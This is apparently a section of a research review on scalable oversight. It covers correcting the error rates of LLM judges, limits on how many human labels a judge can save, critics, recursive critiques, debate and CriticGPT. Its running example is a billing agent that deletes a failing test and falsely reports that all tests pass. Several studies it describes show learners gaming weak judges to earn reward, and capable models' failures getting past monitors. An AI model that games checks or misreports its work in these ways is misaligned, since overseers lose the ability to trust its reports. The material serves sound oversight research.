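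Length is harder to correct for because nobody can swap it between two responses without rewriting them. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that judges prefer longer responses and responses that contain lists, regardless of quality. They doubt that anyone could identify and correct every such bias one at a time. Some biases are very specific to the task. In Li (2026), *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a judge comparing two customer-service agents favoured the one whose success rate was nine points lower, because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored.

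### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

A judge with a low overall error rate can still give a badly wrong estimate of how common a behaviour is when that behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misaligned behaviour. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
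| Not misaligned | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies 97.9% of the transcripts correctly, but it flags 2.88% of them, nearly three times the true rate, and 198 of its 288 flags are false. It is still useful as a filter, because people can read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000, but the 2.88% needs correcting before it is used as an estimate of the true rate.

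The judge's sensitivity is the share of misaligned transcripts it flags, here 0.90. Its specificity is the share of the others it passes, here 0.98. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$\text{observed rate}=\theta\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.0288+0.98-1}{0.90+0.98-1}=\frac{0.0088}{0.88}=0.01.$$

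Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. The formula estimates the rate of misbehaviour but cannot show which flags are false.

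The developer has to estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have labelled, and small mistakes in these estimates matter when the behaviour is rare. If the developer put the specificity at 99%, the same 2.88% would give a corrected rate of 2.1%. At 97%, the formula would give −0.1%, as if the model never misbehaved. Measuring specificity on 200 harmless transcripts leaves a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance alone could produce either mistake. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into harmless transcripts. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the work, which in this example gives about 15 harmless transcripts for every misaligned one.

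The labelled set can have a different rate of misbehaviour from the transcripts under test. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if, say, half the labelled transcripts are misaligned, as long as the judge's rates of false alarms and missed misbehaviour are the same on both sets. Often they are not. For example, a judge may almost never raise a false alarm on ordinary chats but regularly do so on the command logs of coding agents.

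A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The correction made the estimate worse because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and dividing by a small number enlarges any mismatch in the error rates. That number was only about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

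Li studied a comparison that developers make constantly, between a new version of an agent and the old one. For coding agents, using the judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed code changes when the agent was more capable. The pattern was similar on a set of web tasks labelled by experts, where all 15 automatic evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and Llama 3.3's less often. These results concern task failures rather than misconduct. But if a more capable model's misconduct is also more convincing, error rates measured on its predecessor would make it look better aligned than it is.

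### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowed error rates. People label a small random sample of the outputs under test. The judge labels the same sample and a much larger set, and the sample shows how far the judge is off on average. A refined version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

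$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

$\bar Y$ is the rate that people find in the sample, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the rate the judge finds in the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the rate the judge finds in the large set. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge's rates affect the estimate, with no effect at 0 and full weight at 1.

Suppose people label 500 more transcripts from the same source and find 6 misaligned ones, or 1.2%. The judge flags 15 of the 500, or 3.0%, compared with 2.88% of the original 10,000. With full weight on the difference between the judge's two rates, the estimate is 1.2 + (2.88 − 3.0) = 1.08%. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the judge's bias affects both rates equally and cancels out.

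A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. In this example, the 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Adding the judge at full weight raises it to 0.66, because the judge misclassifies 208 transcripts in 10,000 and only 100 are misaligned. The best weight is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.38, the same precision as roughly 680 human labels without a judge.

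With plenty of judge labels and the best weight, the share of human labels saved is about $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here it is 0.27. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the corresponding rule for comparing two systems, which uses the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones. The paper proposes choosing automatic metrics by how many human labels they save. By this measure, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can be useful if it does so consistently.

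The choice between prediction-powered inference and the older Rogan–Gladen formula depends on where the human labels come from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples when the labelled sample and the test data come from the same source. Lee and colleagues object that the sources often differ. If people labelled last month's transcripts and misbehaviour has since become more common, prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate, but the Rogan–Gladen formula does not, as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference also generally needs new human labels for every model. It had these labels in Fiedler's biology comparison and identified the right winner, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points rather than 4.8.

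### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can save only so many human labels, however many judgments it makes. Their result holds under these conditions:

- The true score of each output is 0 or 1, and so is the judge's score.
- The human labels cover a random sample of outputs. The judge scores this sample and any number of further outputs, also drawn at random.
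- The estimate must be unbiased, and it uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts or responses.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model earns a score of 1. If $A$ is the judge's rate of agreement and $b$ is the model's true average score, then $0.5\le A\le b$.

Under these conditions, using a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed to reach a given precision.

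The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first use a standard result from statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, to show that no unbiased estimate beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight, which multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They then show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when $0.5\le A\le b$. For example, if each of the 10,000 transcripts is scored 1 when the model behaved well, $b$ is 0.99, and $A\le b$ means that the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. The most useful judge that meets this condition catches all 100 misaligned transcripts and wrongly flags 100 others, so half of its flags are false. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.495. As misbehaviour becomes rarer, the highest possible $\rho^2$ under this condition approaches one half but never reaches it.

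The condition compares the judge's accuracy with how often the model behaves well, so it is easily met when misbehaviour is rare. People usually summarise it as "the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges", which makes it sound like a problem only for the newest and strongest models. In the worked example, the judge is right 97.9% of the time and the model behaves well 99% of the time, so the limit applies. To escape it, the judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 1% of transcripts, or fewer than one in 10,000 if the model misbehaved only once in 10,000.

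In practice the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses, the gain with GPT-4 as judge stayed below two for every model. Letting the judge express its confidence instead of answering yes or no increased the gain, but not above two for frontier models. Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge is better than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the effective number of labels by at most four.

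They also name ways around the limit. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, or there may be enough data to train a specialised evaluator. Both are possible for a critic that has the agent's log, so such a critic could be right far more often than the agent.

Later results are mixed. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to correct a judge with the Rogan–Gladen formula or to measure the model directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' responses, direct measurement was better for all seven judges they tried, though correction with Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the correction worthwhile. Newer judges do not always agree closely with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences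 between chatbots 68.3% of the time.

A judge helps even less when comparing two versions of an agent. In Li's coding experiments, the true labels came from running each project's tests. Adding the judge to 80 tasks labelled this way narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer labels. Both versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so only a few tasks show a difference between them, and the judge has to be right about those.

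The limit assumes that people label outputs chosen at random. For rare behaviour, they can get a much more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using the judge's results to select what they read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends using automatic scores to organise the human sample before trying more elaborate corrections. In the worked example, people could read all 288 flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the 9,712 that the judge passed. The estimated rate across all 10,000 transcripts would then have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.34 if people read 788 transcripts chosen at random.

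Most of that gain comes from the 90 misaligned transcripts that the judge caught. The 10 it missed are scattered among thousands of harmless ones, and the 500 would have a 59% chance of including none of them. If the judge shares blind spots with the model it is judging, the transcripts it missed may also matter most.

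## Scalable beyond human ability: judging work the supervisor could not do

The statistical corrections for a judge's errors all assume that people can label at least a sample of outputs correctly, but for some outputs nobody available can do this. A critic is scalable in the second sense if it lets supervisors correctly assess work that they could not assess on their own.

Suppose the billing agent says it deleted the test because the test misapplied a country's tax rules, and the supervisor knows nothing about those rules. A critic might reply that the rules require rounding once per invoice, that the deleted test did this correctly, and that the relevant paragraph is on page 12 of the tax office's guide. The supervisor would never have found the error alone, but can open the guide and read the paragraph.

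Using a critic to help judge work the supervisor could not do depends on three assumptions. Finding a flaw must be easier than producing flawless work, or a critic no stronger than the learner would miss the learner's mistakes. The critic must be able to explain the flaw in words. And a weaker supervisor must be able to check that explanation, which would be much harder for a tax question that depended on conflicting court rulings.

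### People find more flaws with a critic's help

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes the founding experiment. The team collected more than 6,000 requests to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, based on about 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Paid labellers wrote summaries, critiques of summaries and improved versions. The team trained one model on all of these tasks, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summariser.

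In the main test, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to help them. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws, at every level of severity, though most of the extra ones were minor. On the model's own summaries, labellers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found something 78% of the time, and the average rating fell to 4.9.

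The labellers might have believed whatever the model wrote. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked some labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's help. The writers of the summaries judged assisted critiques valid about as often as unassisted ones (71% and 73%).

This was still supervision within human ability. The labellers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and any of them could have found the flaws by reading carefully enough. The critic made up for their limited attention, which is easier than making up for limited understanding. The study also found that as models grew, labellers found fewer flaws in their summaries, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to hold in general, and the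 trend was less clear on artificial tasks.

### Noticing a flaw and putting it into words

A model may rate a summary as poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues put three abilities on one scale, by testing how well each one helps to pick the better of two answers:

- **Generation (G).** The model writes one answer. The score is the average quality of such answers.
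- **Discrimination (D).** The model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The score is the average quality of the answers it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C).** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The score is the average quality of the answers that come off better.

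Suppose a model gets 60% of addition problems right. When it answers a problem twice, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Choosing well only helps in the last case. If the model's own ratings pick out the right answer in three-quarters of these mixed pairs, accuracy rises to 36 + 36 = 72%. If a person using its critiques picks the right answer in two-thirds of them, accuracy rises to 36 + 32 = 68%. The gap between generation and discrimination is 12 points, and the gap between generation and critique is 8. The gap between critique and discrimination is the remaining 4 points, the part of the model's ability to recognise bad answers that its critiques do not convey to the person.

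In the experiments, this last gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. For summaries, it stayed roughly the same size as the models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also became better at recognising bad answers, so their critiques left out about as much as before.

The gap was negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because a person (or, in these artificial tasks, a program) checks the critiques but not the discriminator's judgments. A critic can name a digit that it only suspects is wrong, and the checker will reject the critique if the digit is right. A positive gap is also ambiguous, because a model may recognise poor summaries partly by signs that are not flaws, such as the writing style of a less careful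 labeller.

OpenAI later applied the approach to code with CriticGPT. Experiments with current models suggest that a weaker judge can use much of what a critic detects. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong models criticise solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge the solutions. In three of five pairs of models, a judge that read the critique classified the solutions almost exactly as well as the critic did. The critic also stated whether it agreed with the solution, so the judge could have copied its verdict. But Elasky and colleagues reviewed these judges' correct verdicts and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairs, the critique did not help.

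### Is checking easier than producing?

Researchers call a model's advantage at checking answers over producing them the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by how much checking improves the answers. A generator $f$ answers prompts, and $J(f)$ is the average quality of its answers. A verifier $g$, which can be the same model, gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, for instance 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap is

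$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f),$$

where $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the generator's answers after this weighting. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question are right, and the verifier keeps 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it keeps, 0.32/0.44, or 73%, are right, so the gap is 33 points. A verifier that kept right and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 33 points out of 60, or 55%.

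*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler definition, in which there is a gap if a verifier choosing among several answers is right more often than a single answer would be. A majority vote counts as a verifier, and it produced a gap on three sets of test problems. A model can therefore have a positive gap without being able to find the flaw in any particular answer.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with training compute when the checking method was suitable. The smallest models had no gap. On trivia questions, checking changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for models of every size. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that has never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

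Checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated digits, while solving large puzzles is hard even in theory. Surprisingly, only the largest of four Qwen-2 models benefited from checking its own solutions to 4-by-4 puzzles. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it approved were right. For the three smaller models, approved solutions were right about as often as solutions overall, which suggests they could not carry out even this easy check reliably.

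Comparisons between different models matter most for supervision. When only one model's size changed, the gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. The gap was not always positive when a small model checked a larger one.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results on facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. At each stage of training, they tested whether the models could state a fact and whether they could tell it from a false version. The models learned to recognise facts before they could state them, and with enough training the gap usually closed. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much has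 been written about them. So checking facts is easier than recalling them mainly when the facts appear in the training data often enough for a model to recognise them but too rarely for it to recall them.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions and continued training. The models then stated the new versions but still accepted the old ones as true. A critic with this problem could approve a billing report that relies on last year's tax rules, even if the critic would state the current rules correctly when asked.

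Some questions may have no easier check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Judging a proposal may require answering complex economic questions, and judging those answers may require predicting the effects of climate change.

### When the critic shares the learner's blind spots

Models that answer well also tend to judge well. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to a baseline model's, and again by how closely their choices between two responses matched GPT-4o's. The correlation between the two rankings, which they call generation-evaluation consistency, was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly technical requests, 0.94 on the more varied WildBench, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended requests. "Alignment" here broadly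 means responding well to instructions.

Liu and colleagues calculated these figures after dropping every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. This removed more than half of the comparisons on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and without it the correlation was much lower. A model might also do well in both rankings only because it resembles GPT-4o. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they combined their test of judging with a test of instruction-following that needs no judge, the resulting ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes.

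The high correlation between rankings suggests that a stronger learner would make a stronger critic, and that a supervising model weaker at the task will usually also be worse at judging work on it. It does not mean that a model judges its own answers well. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models marked their own answers to mathematics problems as wrong.

Even a good judge may favour its own responses. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. A different model may also be a biased judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

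Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models choose the same answer, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compares this with how often they would do so if their mistakes were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The full version also accounts for the models' confidence. Suppose a learner and a critic each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. The critic then shares 55% of the learner's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

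Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it marked was 0.84. Some correlation is justified because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and there is no established way to do this.

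Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, using a critic from another developer will protect less and less against shared blind spots. The trend could also make supervision by weaker models less effective. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

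In the loop that Huang and colleagues propose, the learner and the critic can be the same model. Song and colleagues tested a simple version of this by repeatedly having models judge their own answers and training them on the ones they approved. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

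### Critiques of critiques

If people cannot assess a critique, they may still be able to assess a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a manager who reviews a subordinate's assessment without going through all the details. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, writes an analysis and gives its own answer. A second-level critic does the same after reading the two answers and two first-level critiques. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

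The team first tried this with 32 university graduates, who answered multiple-choice questions and criticised one another's work. Each level takes more work than the last, and a third-level critique takes about as much as seven separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated what a simple vote would achieve with the same amount of work.

| Test | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level | Vote among seven answers |
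|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 57.0% |

In mathematics, voting alone produced about 20 of the 27 points of improvement. In English, it produced 8 of the 18, so critiques contributed more there. Neither comparison involved work beyond the participants' ability, since they all had similar skills.

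A second experiment came closer to that situation. The same people assessed answers by Qwen2.5-72B to mathematics questions that most of them found too hard. On their own, they got 43.8% right, while the model averaged 63.3%. After reading two of the model's answers, they reached 68.8%, and after also reading two of its critiques, 70.3%. So people improved on the judgement of a model that was better at the task than they were. Adding a third level, with further critiques, lowered their accuracy to 65.6%, and it also lowered accuracy in two of the other three combinations of model and test. The gains at the lower levels are encouraging, but the results do not support the idea that each extra level makes supervision easier.

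When models did all the criticising, adding further levels of criticism usually brought little or no improvement. The reason is clearest when both original answers were wrong. As the first critic, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer in only 1.1% of these cases, and two more levels made almost no difference. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 13.6% at the first level to 2.7% at the third. When critics miss the same errors, adding more of them can make a wrong answer look better supported.

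### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. This gives each model a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, but part of that benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the useful passages. When the judge had all the information, debate often helped little or not at all.

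Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see both the problem and the proposed solution. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. In the table, the gain is the difference from consultancy, and the last column is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

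| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain (points) | Checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

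Even a judge that was poor at the task could benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only about one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges more often summarised its objections without checking them. Every model, including those in these two pairs, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a generation-verification gap alone was not enough to make debate useful.

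Elasky and colleagues regard this condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the prompt, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one. In the three successful pairs, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of this improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

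Human judges have also benefited from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but many judges still chose the wrong statement, and guessing would have achieved 50%. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

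AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When judges from the same model discussed a case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed when the panel mixed different models, as one would expect if shared blind spots were part of the problem.

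Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge that had no access to the answer key. The trained model played both the learner and the critic. The learner earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it.

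Without a critic, the learner soon began producing wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. A critic can therefore help even when it is the same model as the learner. This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, since without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing more.

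Further rounds of argument may help more here than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but Kenton and colleagues found that letting the learner reply to the critique made up for this.

The models can instead settle their differences and give the judge an agreed answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but made stronger judges slightly worse. Weak judges may find a step-by-step agreement easier to follow than two sophisticated arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge sees only the agreed answer.

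### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need them to tell whether supervision worked. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) instead uses two tasks without an answer key. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. They assume that experts can still judge such work but have time to judge only a small part of it.

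In each task, a copy of the learner served as the everyday judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, played the human expert and wrote detailed feedback on a limited number of outputs. Training went as follows:

1. The judge learns to imitate the expert's written assessments of the learner's early outputs.
2. The learner trains on the judge's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert assesses a fresh batch of the learner's outputs, because the learner has begun to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
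4. The judge trains on the new assessments, and the learner continues.

Ye and Benton measured success by the expert's own scores. Training the learner directly on these scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, but it required around 100,000 expert assessments. With an untrained judge and no expert feedback, the learner achieved 8% of this improvement for stories and 39% for plans. With the updated judge, it achieved about 80% of the improvement for stories using up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and the full improvement using three times fewer. For plans, it achieved the full improvement using ten times fewer.

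The written feedback was essential to this. A judge that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit, and the learner's stories began to worsen within 200 steps of each update. A judge that learned from the feedback alone did as well as one that had both. Putting the expert's advice in the judge's instructions, without retraining it, achieved at most about 35% of the improvement.

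The method lets a limited amount of expertise cover more work, but it still needs an expert who can recognise good work. In both tasks, the expert was a stronger model than the learner. If the learner were stronger, the judge would learn to miss whatever the expert missed, and the expert's scores would not reveal the problem.

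## Whether the flaws a critic reports are real

Supervisors who cannot assess a piece of work themselves have to rely on what the critic tells them about it, so they need its criticism to be faithful. Huang and colleagues leave this word undefined, and it can mean at least four things. In the billing example, a critique might be faithful in any of these senses:

- Its claims are true of the response. "You deleted the partial-refund test" is true if the log shows the deletion.
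- Its confidence matches its accuracy. If the critic says it is 90% sure that the new code also miscalculates full refunds, then about nine in ten of the claims it makes with that confidence should be true.
- Its reasons justify its verdict. The complaint that the report was too long was true, and so was the verdict "bad", but the length was not what made the report bad.
- Its reasons are the ones that produced its verdict. A critic might mention the deleted test although it would have rejected any report written in that style.

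A critique can be faithful in one sense but not another. For example, a critic may correctly report a deleted test but be just as confident about a security bug it made up. Truth and calibrated confidence are the easiest kinds of faithfulness to test, because researchers can check a sample of claims against the facts without knowing how the critic reached them.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a critic's claims match the real flaws:

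$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims in the critique}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{real flaws the critique identifies}}{\text{all real flaws in the response}}.$$

Suppose the billing agent's work has four flaws: the rounding error, the deleted test, the false statement that all tests pass, and a debugging file that exposes customers' names. One critic makes five claims, three of which correctly identify different flaws, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A more cautious critic reports only the deleted test, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. A third lists twenty complaints that include all four flaws, so its recall is 100% but its precision is 20%.

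Precision is fairly easy to measure if somebody can check each claim. Recall is harder because it requires a complete list of flaws, which nobody has for real work. Benchmarks therefore usually test whether a critic finds one known flaw, which can distort precision. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of automatic code reviewers, measures precision as the share of all comments that identify the known bug. Correctly reporting a different bug lowers this score, so the benchmark separately counts comments that are useful in other ways.

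### CriticGPT and planted bugs

One way to obtain a known flaw is to plant it. OpenAI did this in 2024 to train CriticGPT, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also try an existing critic on the code, which should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
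2. The same contractor compares three critiques written by models with their own description of the bug, and rates each one.
3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Planting a bug gives the contractors something definite to look for. They often disagreed about which critique of ordinary flawed code was better, but agreed much more often when they had a description of a planted bug.

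OpenAI then added a search. CriticGPT's critiques quote passages of code and comment on each. The search repeatedly makes the critic start a new quotation, tries four continuations and keeps the best two. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ the number of highlighted passages, and $\lambda$ a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with a bonus of 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints, so $\lambda$ lets the user trade precision for recall without retraining the critic.

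For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, about as often as they preferred them to ChatGPT's. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did, so the preference for its critiques is weak evidence that its claims were true. The overall rating also covered thoroughness, style and general usefulness, and according to the paper, style can inflate such preferences.

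OpenAI also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of people working alone 60.4% of the time. The teams covered the severe problems about as well as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs, though still more than unassisted people. People helped mainly by filtering CriticGPT's comments, but they did so imperfectly, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes labelled code wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

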